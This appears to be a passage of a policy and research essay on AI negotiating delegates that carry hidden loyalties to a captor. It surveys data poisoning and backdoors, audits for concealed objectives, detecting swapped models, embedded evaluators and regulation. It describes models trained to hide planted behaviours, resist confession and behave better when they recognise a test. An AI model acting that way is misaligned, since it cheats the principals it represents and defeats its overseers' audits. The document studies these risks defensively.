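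These methods look promising against simple backdoors, but a secret loyalty may have no single trigger or fixed response. A delegate that weighs the captor's interests in every offer might rely on the same abilities it uses to weigh everyone else's interests. A method that removes a planted password trigger could easily leave this loyalty intact.

### What fine-tuning costs

Good tuning examples need an expert to write them. If a negotiator earning $60 an hour spends half an hour on each of 1,000 examples, they cost $30,000. Suppose a delegate has a 5% chance of a hidden tilt that takes 10% of the value of the principal's deals, and tuning cuts that chance by 80%. Tuning would then save 0.4% of the deals' value on average, so the principal would need $7.5 million of deals to recover the cost of the examples alone. Most small principals would need another reason to tune, such as teaching the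 delegate their priorities.

Tuning can also make the delegate less capable. He and colleagues applied a standard form of reinforcement learning to a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 47% to 25%, and it still followed wrong hints about 75% of the time. When a short round of supervised tuning came first, accuracy fell only to 41%. *Suppression hierarchy*, a project page covering models from 3 to 20 billion parameters, reports that of the five methods tested, only supervised fine-tuning reliably removed hidden objectives. The attempts to clean the Llama models also made them a fair amount less capable, though the researchers thought further training could mostly reverse this, but the Gemma model's score on a test of general knowledge did not fall. A principal without an expert could easily choose a method that weakens the delegate and leaves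 the tilt in place.

Bad examples in the tuning data can cause new problems. Dubiński and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved normally on standard questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful. They also tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. That model almost never misbehaved on standard questions, but it did so ten times as often, in 0.41% of answers, when the instructions resembled the insecure code. A firm that tunes its delegate on records of its own negotiators deceiving suppliers might get one that sometimes deceives the firm.

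A principal can reuse the examples with each new base model, but has to repeat the training and the tests. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro less than four months after Kimi K3 was in use.

Finally, fine-tuning creates new ways to capture the delegate, through the examples and the people who prepare them. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned data, in either the original training or later tuning, the main way to attack a model's integrity. A contractor who writes a community's examples learns the community's priorities and could use the examples to plant a loyalty in the delegate. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger planted one even when poisoned conversations made up only about 3% of the tuning data. The model acted on the loyalty in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it.

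That percentage makes the attack look easier than it was. Lamerton and Roger diluted the poison by adding harmless data, and each model still saw roughly 48,000 poisoned samples during training. A contractor could not hide that many in a set of 1,000 examples, though a simple trigger with a fixed response needed fewer than 1,000 poisoned samples. They found that an AI model reading the data could pick out poisoned conversations, though its precision dropped as the poisoned share fell. A principal should therefore have someone other than the contractor check the examples.

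### Are many tuned copies of one model diverse?

Zhan and colleagues note that the software company Cursor built its programming model, Composer 2, by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If a hundred villages each tuned their own copy of Kimi, their delegates would have different priorities but could all inherit the same hidden loyalty.

How much the tuning protects them as a group depends on how much of the loyalty it removes. Suppose the base model has a 5% chance of carrying a loyalty, and tuning leaves a fraction r of the tilted negotiations still tilted. Across many negotiations, the tilted share is then about r if the base model is captured and zero if it isn't. With p as the chance of capture,

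average tilted share = rp

variance of tilted share = r²p(1 − p)

This is the earlier formula for variance with r² in place of H, and it doesn't depend on the number of tuned copies. If r is 0.20, as with the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model, r² is 0.04. The villages face as little variation as if they used 25 equal, independent providers, and their average risk falls from 5% to 1%. If r is 0.76, as with the backdoor prepared to last, r² is 0.58, and the villages are no better protected against a mass capture than if they used two independent providers.

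In practice r would vary from village to village. The Gemma results suggest that different learning rates alone could leave some delegates almost honest and others almost unchanged. Villages that compared their deals might then notice that some delegates were consistently softer on the construction firm. They would lose that chance if they all used the same examples and settings. A dishonest contractor hired by every village could also give all the delegates a new loyalty, even if Kimi had none. Dividing the villages equally between two makers' models would halve the variance for any value of r, provided the two makers' risks of capture were equal and independent.

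## Can independent audits find a captured delegate?

Independent audits can sometimes find a captured delegate, but a clean audit lowers the probability of capture without ruling it out. Records of past deals can reveal a bias once there are hundreds or thousands of comparable deals. In recent experiments, auditors who examined the model itself found between about a fifth and four fifths of planted behaviours, depending on the model and on what they could see. The audit must also cover the model that customers actually use, and outsiders can rarely confirm that it does when the weights are secret. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside auditors work inside their offices, but both companies keep some control over what the auditors publish.

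### How many deals reveal a tilt?

A principal will rarely notice a slightly worse deal, as Anthropic's office marketplace showed. An auditor with the records of many deals has a better chance, because averaging across them reduces ordinary variation and makes a consistent bias easier to detect.

Suppose the settlements of similar deals have a standard deviation of 20% of their average value, and a captured delegate's settlements are 2% worse than an honest one's. The average of n deals then has a standard error of 20%/√n. The auditor wants a test that accuses an honest provider only 5% of the time and catches a tilted one 80% of the time. These conditions require the tilt to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, so

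n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20% / 2%)² ≈ 785

This assumes the auditor already knows what an honest delegate would have won on average. Usually the auditor has to estimate that from another provider's deals, which vary just as much. This doubles the variance of the difference, so the auditor needs 1,570 deals from each provider.

| Tilt | Deals needed if the honest average is known | Deals needed from each of two providers |
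|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 63 |
| 5% | 126 | 252 |
| 2% | 785 | 1,570 |
| 1% | 3,140 | 6,280 |

A firm that makes 50 deals a year would need almost 16 years to detect a 2% tilt, even if it knew the average result an honest delegate would get. A hundred such firms that pooled their records would need about eight weeks. The retailer that gives each of three providers 100 supplier contracts could reliably detect a difference between any two of them only if it were about 8% or more. A community with a single dam to negotiate can use this method only by learning from other people's deals.

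Pooling works less well when one provider dominates. If the pool reflects the market, and a provider has a share s of it, the total number of deals needed to compare that provider with everyone else is

785 / (s(1 − s))

The auditor needs 3,140 deals if the provider has half the market, about 8,700 if it has 90% and about 79,000 if it has 99%. The scarce deals are always those from outside the dominant provider, and the auditor needs at least 785 of them, however many deals the provider itself has. Under a monopoly there are no such deals, so the auditor would have to use deals that humans negotiated or deals from before the suspected capture, and either could differ for reasons unrelated to capture.

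### Telling a tilt from a weak delegate

A gap between two providers may only mean that one has the better negotiator, so the auditor should also check whether the gap widens when the suspected captor has a stake in the deal. If the construction firm has captured provider A, A's delegates should fall further behind B's in deals that affect the firm than in deals that don't. This comparison has four groups of deals, and each group needs about 3,140 deals to detect a 2% tilt.

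An auditor who suspects the right captor needs far fewer deals to detect the tilt. Suppose the firm has a stake in one deal in 50. Its 2% tilt then lowers the average of all deals by only 0.04%, and an auditor with no suspect would need nearly two million deals to detect it, even if the auditor knew what an honest provider would average. An auditor who looked only at the deals affecting the firm would need 785 of them, from a pool of about 39,000. But testing many suspects produces false alarms. With 20 suspects and a 5% error rate, an honest provider would fail one test on average. Cutting the error rate to 0.25% per suspect would reduce this to one failed test in every 20 such audits, but would almost double the number of relevant deals needed for each suspect, to about 1,500.

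The auditor can also stage negotiations instead of waiting for real ones. The delegate bargains over the same land twice, once with the construction firm as the buyer and once with a similar company. Because only the buyer changes, the results should vary much less than in real negotiations. If the difference within each pair has a standard deviation of 5%, about 50 pairs are enough to detect a 2% tilt. At the $15 per negotiation estimated earlier for a hosted Kimi delegate, those 100 negotiations would cost $1,500. However, a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in a real negotiation, so this method works best alongside real records.

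### Searching the model for a planted objective

Deal records reveal a tilt only after principals have lost money. Auditors who examine the model could find it before anyone signs anything.

The best-known trial of this kind is reported in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it, and three succeeded. According to Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data. The team that could only query the model failed, and most outside auditors have only that level of access.

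One failed team is weak evidence, since it may have been unlucky or less skilled. The successful teams had both weights and data, so comparing the teams can't show which helped more. Still, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that some planted loyalties have escaped audits that only question the model.

A much larger test had more complicated results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had further training not to admit it. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it could make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and one correct guess counted as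 a success.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most helpful tool, in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and collected the responses, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models with the most effective training against confession. Across all tools, the agent uncovered the secrets of the hardest group only 22.2% of the time.

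These results may not contradict the trial with human teams, where deep access appeared decisive, because the AI agent had no training data to search and the human teams may have made better use of the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often failed to act on useful evidence. For example, one tool pointed to programming-contest problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A stronger agent might use more of the evidence it finds, and by late 2026 many models were stronger than Haiku 4.5.

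One of the 14 behaviours comes close to what a captured delegate would do. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everybody else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another, because the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic. A similar test on a delegate might show which counterparties its training focused on. Ordinary customers may be unable to run it, since the tool bypasses the normal chat format.

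### Newer tests

Two methods published in autumn 2026 look for hidden behaviour by training the model, or a copy of it, a little further.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train the suspect model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small part of its parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up faster. They tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes pretends to have run code. When they tuned 5% of the adjustable parameters, the model learned to do this openly 64% as strongly as when they tuned all of them. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model, the figure was zero.

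The method also distinguished five smaller models with planted behaviours from honest controls, which ten ways of prompting had failed to do. It distinguished models with seven of the *AuditBench* behaviours from an untouched model, even though the examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. An auditor could therefore tune one copy of a delegate to favour the construction firm and other copies to favour similar firms, then see which copy learned fastest. The auditor would still have to suspect the firm, and would need access to either the weights or a suitable tuning service. Kane and colleagues chose the seven models partly because their behaviours were clear, and did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

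Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, audit a copy of the suspect model instead. They train a second model, the student, to imitate the suspect's answers to everyday questions, then question the student about itself. The idea is that the student may pick up the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. They tested this on 14 of the *AuditBench* models. Under the most direct questioning, the originals revealed their behaviour in about 22% of answers and the students, at their peak, in 65%. An AI auditor that saw three random answers and had no list of possible behaviours named at least the topic of the behaviour 78% of the time for the students, against 38% for the originals.

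When the original model had no hidden behaviour, the student trained to imitate it rarely reported one. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at most 1.5% of the student's answers matched, though the rate reached 16.5% for two vaguer ones. The gains were much smaller when the student came from a different base model, so Prasanna and colleagues recommend using an earlier version of the suspect model as the student. If the model is closed, only the provider has that version. The method also helped much less with models that seemed unable to describe their own behaviour, and a delegate with a narrow trigger could well be one of them.

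| What the auditor could use | Behaviour found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0 of 1 team | Marks and colleagues |
| Weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams | Marks and colleagues |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Chat and the best prompt-writing tool | 58.0% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Average of all tools, hardest models | 22.2% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
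| Three answers from the original model | 38% (topic) | Prasanna and colleagues |
| Three answers from a student | 78% (topic) | Prasanna and colleagues |

If a provider has a 5% chance of capture and an audit finds a fraction d of captured models, the chance of capture after a clean audit is

0.05(1 − d) / (1 − 0.05d)

Suppose 5% of models are captured. If an audit catches 58% of captured models, the chance that a model that passes is captured falls to 2.2%. If the audit catches only 22.2%, the chance falls to 3.9%. These figures assume that the audit never accuses an honest model. If it catches 58% of captured models but also wrongly accuses 5% of honest ones, only 38% of the models it accuses are captured, so an accusation should lead to a closer investigation rather than an immediate ban. Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behavior, so its success rates don't show how often an auditor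 would suspect an innocent model. None of the experiments involved negotiation.

### Reading the training data

The training data might contain direct evidence of tampering, but an auditor is unlikely to find it by reading documents at random. In the poisoning experiment described earlier, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If those documents were of average length, the auditor would have to read about 1.9 million random documents for a 95% chance of seeing one. The auditor could far more practically search for every passage that mentions the construction firm and compare those passages with what the data contain about similar firms.

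Banerjee and Aarne recommend that providers filter out poisoned content and keep records, open to auditors, of what data they used and where it came from. They consider this and every other approach to protecting models from tampering seriously underdeveloped. Auditors need to know where data came from because harmful data may look harmless. When Prasanna and colleagues removed every training example in which the hidden behaviour was visible, their student models admitted to it about as often as before. An auditor should therefore find out whether any of the data came from another AI model, and audit that model too.

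Records of who changed the model, and when, could be even more useful against an insider. Checking them is closer to ordinary accounting, and the auditor doesn't need to guess what the loyalty looks like.

### Is the audited model the one in use?

A provider could show auditors an uncompromised model and serve customers a different one. Research on detecting such swaps mostly concerns companies that quietly substitute a cheaper model, but the same checks could catch a model altered by whoever captured the provider.

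*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to check which model a provider is running. Asking the model what it is doesn't work well, because the provider can instruct it to give another name. Software that recognises writing style had distinguished different companies' models about 98% of the time in earlier work, but in this paper's tests it did no better than chance at telling a model from a compressed version of itself. Standard test questions fail if the provider recognises them and sends them to the genuine model. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each word is much more sensitive, but many providers don't reveal these probabilities, and the auditor also needs a copy of the genuine model.

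*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes a test that needs only the text of the responses, though the auditor must still have the genuine model's weights. The auditor runs that model over each response and calculates

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

where surprise measures how unlikely the model finds the words. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, which makes all the responses more or less surprising together. The auditor corrects for this by adjusting one setting, the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. If too many responses still have a z above 3, a different model probably wrote them.

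With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, the test wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When the provider swapped the model in a tenth of requests, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, it never detected the swap, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, run on the developer's own platform. This is worrying because a captor would probably serve a slightly retrained version of the genuine model, which could be even closer to the original than an older release is.

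A captor could also make the swap only for the river negotiations, and test questions on other subjects would then all get honest answers. The auditor could instead apply the test to messages the delegate sent in the real talks, but for a closed model, only the provider or an auditor with access to its weights could do that.

Special hardware offers a stronger check. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's operator can't read or alter. The chip signs a statement identifying the software and model inside it, and the customer compares this with the fingerprint of the model the auditors examined. When Cai and colleagues tried this with a small model on one NVIDIA chip, total output fell by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. The first word took 16% longer to appear. Models spread across many chips might slow down more.

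The provider has to adopt this system and publish enough about its software for others to check the signature. The signed statement would also have to cover any hidden instructions, because otherwise the provider could serve the audited model with different instructions. Customers would also depend on the chip maker's honesty. If every provider used the same manufacturer's chips, a flaw in the chips or a secret order to the manufacturer could undermine all the guarantees at once. Even a perfect guarantee would confirm only that the delegate is the one the auditors examined, so a delegate with a hidden loyalty they missed would still pass the check.

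### Who audits the providers now?

Until recently, outside auditors usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing comes too late and is too shallow. It points out that some dangers arise while the developer is using a model internally, and that others depend on the developer's controls. Models may also recognise that they are being tested.

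On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced a deeper arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with access like that of its own staff. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, and names two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

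OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a limited assignment.

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for bad behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. A test of its monitoring systems is also planned.
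- Transluce, a research organisation, has six weeks to review the company's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before the public hears of them. Some delay is reasonable, because announcing an unfixed weakness would help attackers. But during the delay, principals keep negotiating through a delegate that may be disloyal.

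The terms for Apollo are the clearest. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask for confidential evidence to be removed from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This gives OpenAI something like a veto over findings that rest only on what its staff say. But Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions.

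NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism but approves of the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not among them, but outsiders can examine their open-weight models without the companies' permission.

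None of the assignments is specifically a search for capture, and some would miss an important form of it. Apollo is looking for models that defy their developers. That would include a model with a loyalty planted by an outsider or a rogue employee, but not one whose loyalty was ordered by the company's owners, because that model would be doing what its developer intended.

### Can the auditors stay independent?

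A provider with something to hide has reason to choose a friendly auditor. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that such ties would disqualify a financial auditor, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

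The most serious of these problems seems to be that the company can end the arrangement. An auditor who expects to lose access over a damaging report has a reason to soften the report. However, Dillingham and colleagues observe that once outside auditing is normal, a company that shuts its auditors out will attract attention. That discourages companies from ending audits, though a company could still quietly narrow an auditor's assignment.

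METR has already shown that it will correct a company it examines. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. In the private version of the report, Anthropic was less certain. METR, which could read both versions, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Only an auditor with inside access could have compared the two versions. Readers, however, saw little of the evidence, and a principal who reads that auditors found no secret loyalty will usually have to trust them without seeing much of the evidence either.

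Government auditors have a different conflict of interest. Dillingham and colleagues expect American agencies to look hard for loyalties to foreign powers or to the AI companies, but see no such incentive for an agency to look for loyalty to the administration it serves. If a national government wanted the dam, its inspectors would be the wrong people to certify the communities' delegates.

### When providers share an auditor

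METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. So a principal who spreads deals across ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude may still be relying on one small nonprofit to assess all three.

Suppose two providers are captured, and an auditor misses a hidden loyalty half the time. If each provider has its own auditor and their mistakes are independent, both loyalties escape detection 25% of the time. If one auditor checks both providers and misses both loyalties whenever it misses one, that rises to 50%. A captor who learned what the shared auditor looks for could also try to avoid detection at both providers.

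A shared auditor can compare companies by the same standard, and what it learns at one may help it at the next. Few people have the necessary skills, so dividing them among many organisations might leave each with too few to find anything.

Using different audit methods probably matters most. In *AuditBench*, the auditing agent did slightly worse overall when it could read summaries from Petri, an automated testing program, than with chat alone. But with the summaries, it found a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17, and a model's hidden concern for animals in 37, down from 60. A second organisation would therefore add much more by using a different approach than by repeating the first one's tests.

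### The risk of letting outsiders in

An auditor who can read a provider's weights, training data and monitoring systems could also leak what they see. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic can now fix them, but until it does, that staff member knows how to get past its defences.

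A rough calculation suggests that giving auditors deep access adds little risk. Suppose a provider has a 5% chance of being captured, insiders account for 2 of those 5 percentage points, and 300 employees have the relevant access. Adding six equally trustworthy auditors would increase the number of people with access by 2% and the capture risk by 0.04 points. Even if each auditor were ten times as likely to be corrupt as an employee, the added risk would be only 0.4 points. If deep access raises the chance of finding a hidden loyalty from 35% to 60%, the chance of an undetected capture falls by 1.25 points, from 3.25% to 2%. Deep access would be worthwhile if it improved detection by that much.

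The calculation leaves out the risk that one corrupt auditor could expose several companies. Someone who holds METR's confidential records might learn the weaknesses of several providers, whereas an employee of one provider can betray only that provider. Providers can limit this risk by keeping the material on their own premises and equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and by assigning different people to each company. Auditors also rarely need permission to change anything, and read-only access would prevent a corrupt auditor from directly planting a loyalty in a delegate, though not from selling what they had read.

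Pooling deal records avoids giving outsiders access to the model, but it exposes the principals instead. A database of what hundreds of firms paid their suppliers would be valuable to those suppliers. The firms could remove names and report only how far each settlement fell above or below an agreed estimate. But they would still have to record whether each suspected captor had a stake in the deal, and in a small region like the river basin, that detail alone might identify the deal.

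## Who would pay for provider diversity, and what can rules do?

Few principals would switch to a smaller provider for the sake of diversity, because they would bear the full disadvantage of a weaker delegate while nearly all of the protection went to other people. Rules can correct some of this. The EU already makes financial firms consider how heavily they depend on each technology supplier, but it doesn't yet directly supervise any specialist AI developer. For a single important negotiation, such as the one over the dam, a limit on how many delegates may share a base model would probably do more. The limit would also push some parties onto weaker delegates, and it would work only if the parties had to disclose which models they use.

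### Why buyers choose too little diversity

Suppose AI delegates make $1 billion of deals a year, capturing all the delegates would do $1 billion of harm, and harm grows with the square of the captured share. A firm with $1 million of those deals uses a provider with 46% of the market. It could switch to a provider with 10% of the market, whose delegates win 2% less. Each provider has an independent 5% chance of being captured.

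The move would cost the firm $20,000 a year. By making the market slightly less concentrated, it would also reduce the average harm from capture by

$1 billion × 0.05 × 0.95 × 2 × (0.46 − 0.10) × 0.001 ≈ $34,000

where 0.001 is the firm's share of all deals. Society would gain at least $14,000, and more if the firm's trading partners pocketed part of what it lost. But if the harm falls on everyone in proportion to their deals, the firm's own share of the $34,000 is only $34, so it stays where it is.

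Diversity isn't always worth the cost, even for society. If capturing every delegate would do less than about $585 million of harm, and the 2% were wasted, the move would cost more than it saved.

Buyers do have one selfish reason to keep a second provider, which is that they might lose the first. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports a speech by Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, about a June export-control directive from the US. The directive covered two advanced models, and their provider suspended access, abruptly cutting Europe off. One model came back weeks later, while the other remained limited to organisations that the US administration had vetted. A bank that lived through this may well pay for a backup. But a backup that handles no deals until the main provider fails leaves the concentration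 index H unchanged, and there is no reason to expect a captured provider to fail.

### When everyone picks the better algorithm

Sharing an algorithm can leave everyone worse off even if nobody has tampered with it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed this with a model of hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

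In a simplified version, the pool contains one outstanding candidate and many ordinary ones. A firm's own evaluator ranks her first 60% of the time, and the algorithm ranks her first 80% of the time. Otherwise, they rank her too low for anyone to hire her. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 42% | 36% |
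| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each firm's chance of hiring the candidate falls from 42% to 40%. With two separate evaluators, she has two chances to be noticed, and one of the firms hires her 84% of the time. When the firms share the algorithm and it misses her, both miss her. In this example, the firms' individual incentives lead both to a worse result only if the algorithm is between 75% and 84% accurate. Above 84%, both firms gain from sharing it.

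Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that some such range exists whenever rankings meet two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each one's first choice must still be better on average than its second. And a firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but in one of them, Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking has no effect.

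The losses in their examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm got an average value of about 0.551 from the algorithm and would have got 0.552 from separate evaluators. In another example the loss was about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, in a broader version of the model, the best possible total is at most twice what the firms get when each chooses selfishly. In the example above, the best arrangement is for one firm to use each method, and somebody then hires the outstanding candidate 92% of the time. Selfish choices produce 80%, so the ratio is only 1.15.

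That limit holds only if rankings are right more often than wrong about any two candidates. Kleinberg and colleagues show that without this condition, the loss has no upper limit. A captured model could break the condition by reliably ranking the captor's offer above better ones whenever the captor has a stake. Ordinary shared mistakes are therefore a fairly weak reason to pay for diversity, and the case for rules depends mostly on capture.

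### Supervising the suppliers of financial firms

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 on digital operational resilience for the financial sector* (2022), usually called the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied since January 2025. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, it covers banks, insurers, investment firms and cryptoasset companies, among others. It doesn't cover retailers or village councils.

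The wording in Advisera's *Article 29* requires a financial firm, before buying technology for an important function, to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm would then have several such contracts with the same supplier or closely connected ones. The firm only has to consider these risks, so it can still choose the market leader. The assessment also concerns the firm's own dependence, whereas the harm in the $1 billion example comes from many firms depending on one provider.

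DORA deals with shared dependence by putting critical suppliers under direct supervision. Under Advisera's *CDR 2024-1502 Article 2*, the first test is whether a supplier's customers make up at least 10% of at least one category of financial firms, by number and by assets. In November 2025, the three European supervisory authorities named 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. They worked from firms' own registers of technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

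Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list, but regulators at a Paris conference on 2 December signalled that DORA could eventually cover specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that AI companies have expressed interest in joining, though there is no timetable. A supplier can also apply to be classed as critical, as PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* notes.

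The supervisors can demand information, inspect a supplier, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose fines. PayTechLaw estimates that there are about 30 supervisors. If each cost €150,000 a year, the team would cost €4.5 million a year, or about €240,000 per supplier. The paperwork at thousands of financial firms probably costs far more.

DORA has two main weaknesses as a protection against capture. First, it aims mostly at outages and cyberattacks, and a model with a secret loyalty keeps running normally. Supervisors could use their inspection powers to examine training records, but they would have to choose to do so. Second, supervisors' reach may be limited. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that DORA's third-party list includes some suppliers' EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' control over cloud providers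 could still be limited. A European subsidiary that only sells an American model could tell inspectors little about how its parent company trained the model.

### Buying from several suppliers

Large buyers can create diversity by dividing their contracts among several providers. Regulators already push some of them, including clearing houses, which guarantee trades between financial firms, to do this with cloud computing (Alexander, 2026, *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*).

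A government could require the same of its own agencies. As with the retailer, moving a third of an agency's deals to providers whose delegates win 2% less would cost about 0.67% of the total value. A government has more reason than a private firm to accept this cost, because a mass capture would also hurt the citizens who pay it. Steady public contracts could also keep a smaller provider in business, so that other customers could use it.

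The rule binds only the buyer that adopts it, and it is easy to meet without diversifying much. An agency could sign contracts with three suppliers and still send 95% of its negotiations to one of them, so the rule should apply to the value of the deals each supplier handles rather than the number of suppliers.

### The right to move a delegate's memory

A delegate that has worked for a firm for two years holds the firm's instructions and preferences and a record of how each supplier bargains. Suppose rebuilding this with a new provider takes 20 hours of work at $60 an hour, or $1,200. A firm with $50,000 of deals a year would need the new delegate to do 2.4% better to recover that cost in the first year. A legal right to export the delegate's memory and settings in a standard format would remove most of the cost, but providers would have to build and maintain the export.

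The right would have little effect if marketplaces could refuse the delegate. LaMontagne reports in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* that in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon. Amazon had accused Perplexity of entering the site without permission. Peyman Shahidi, one of the economists who distinguished bring-your-own agents from bowling-shoe agents, told LaMontagne that the outcome depends partly on which kinds of access regulators protect.

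Portability also doesn't push people towards smaller providers. If a large delegate gets better terms because of its size, as Agranat and Gal expect, easier switching would help it grow faster. Portability is more useful after a capture comes to light, when thousands of principals need to leave quickly. Even then, they should read the notes they are moving. A disloyal delegate could have written that the upstream community will settle for $41 million, and an honest successor might rely on it.

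### A duty of loyalty

The law requires human agents such as lawyers and estate agents to be loyal to their clients. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, argue that AI agents should have the same duty, so that an AI travel agent would have to find the cheapest suitable flight rather than the one that pays its maker a commission. They cite a study from the University of Washington and Princeton in which models usually steered users towards more expensive sponsored products, even when an identical alternative cost half as much.

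They expect companies to reply that nobody can specify loyalty precisely enough for such complex systems. They answer that a company that can't ensure its agent acts in good faith has given a reason not to release it. This answer is too strong as it stands, because nobody can fully guarantee a human agent's good faith either, and the law mostly punishes disloyalty after it happens.

The duty would bind providers and cost them commissions and some advertising income. It would work best against owners who want a tilt and against side payments, because in both cases someone at the company knowingly breaks the law. It would do much less against an insider or poisoned data, unless the law also required reasonable care in protecting the model. A government that orders a tilt can presumably also exempt the provider from the duty.

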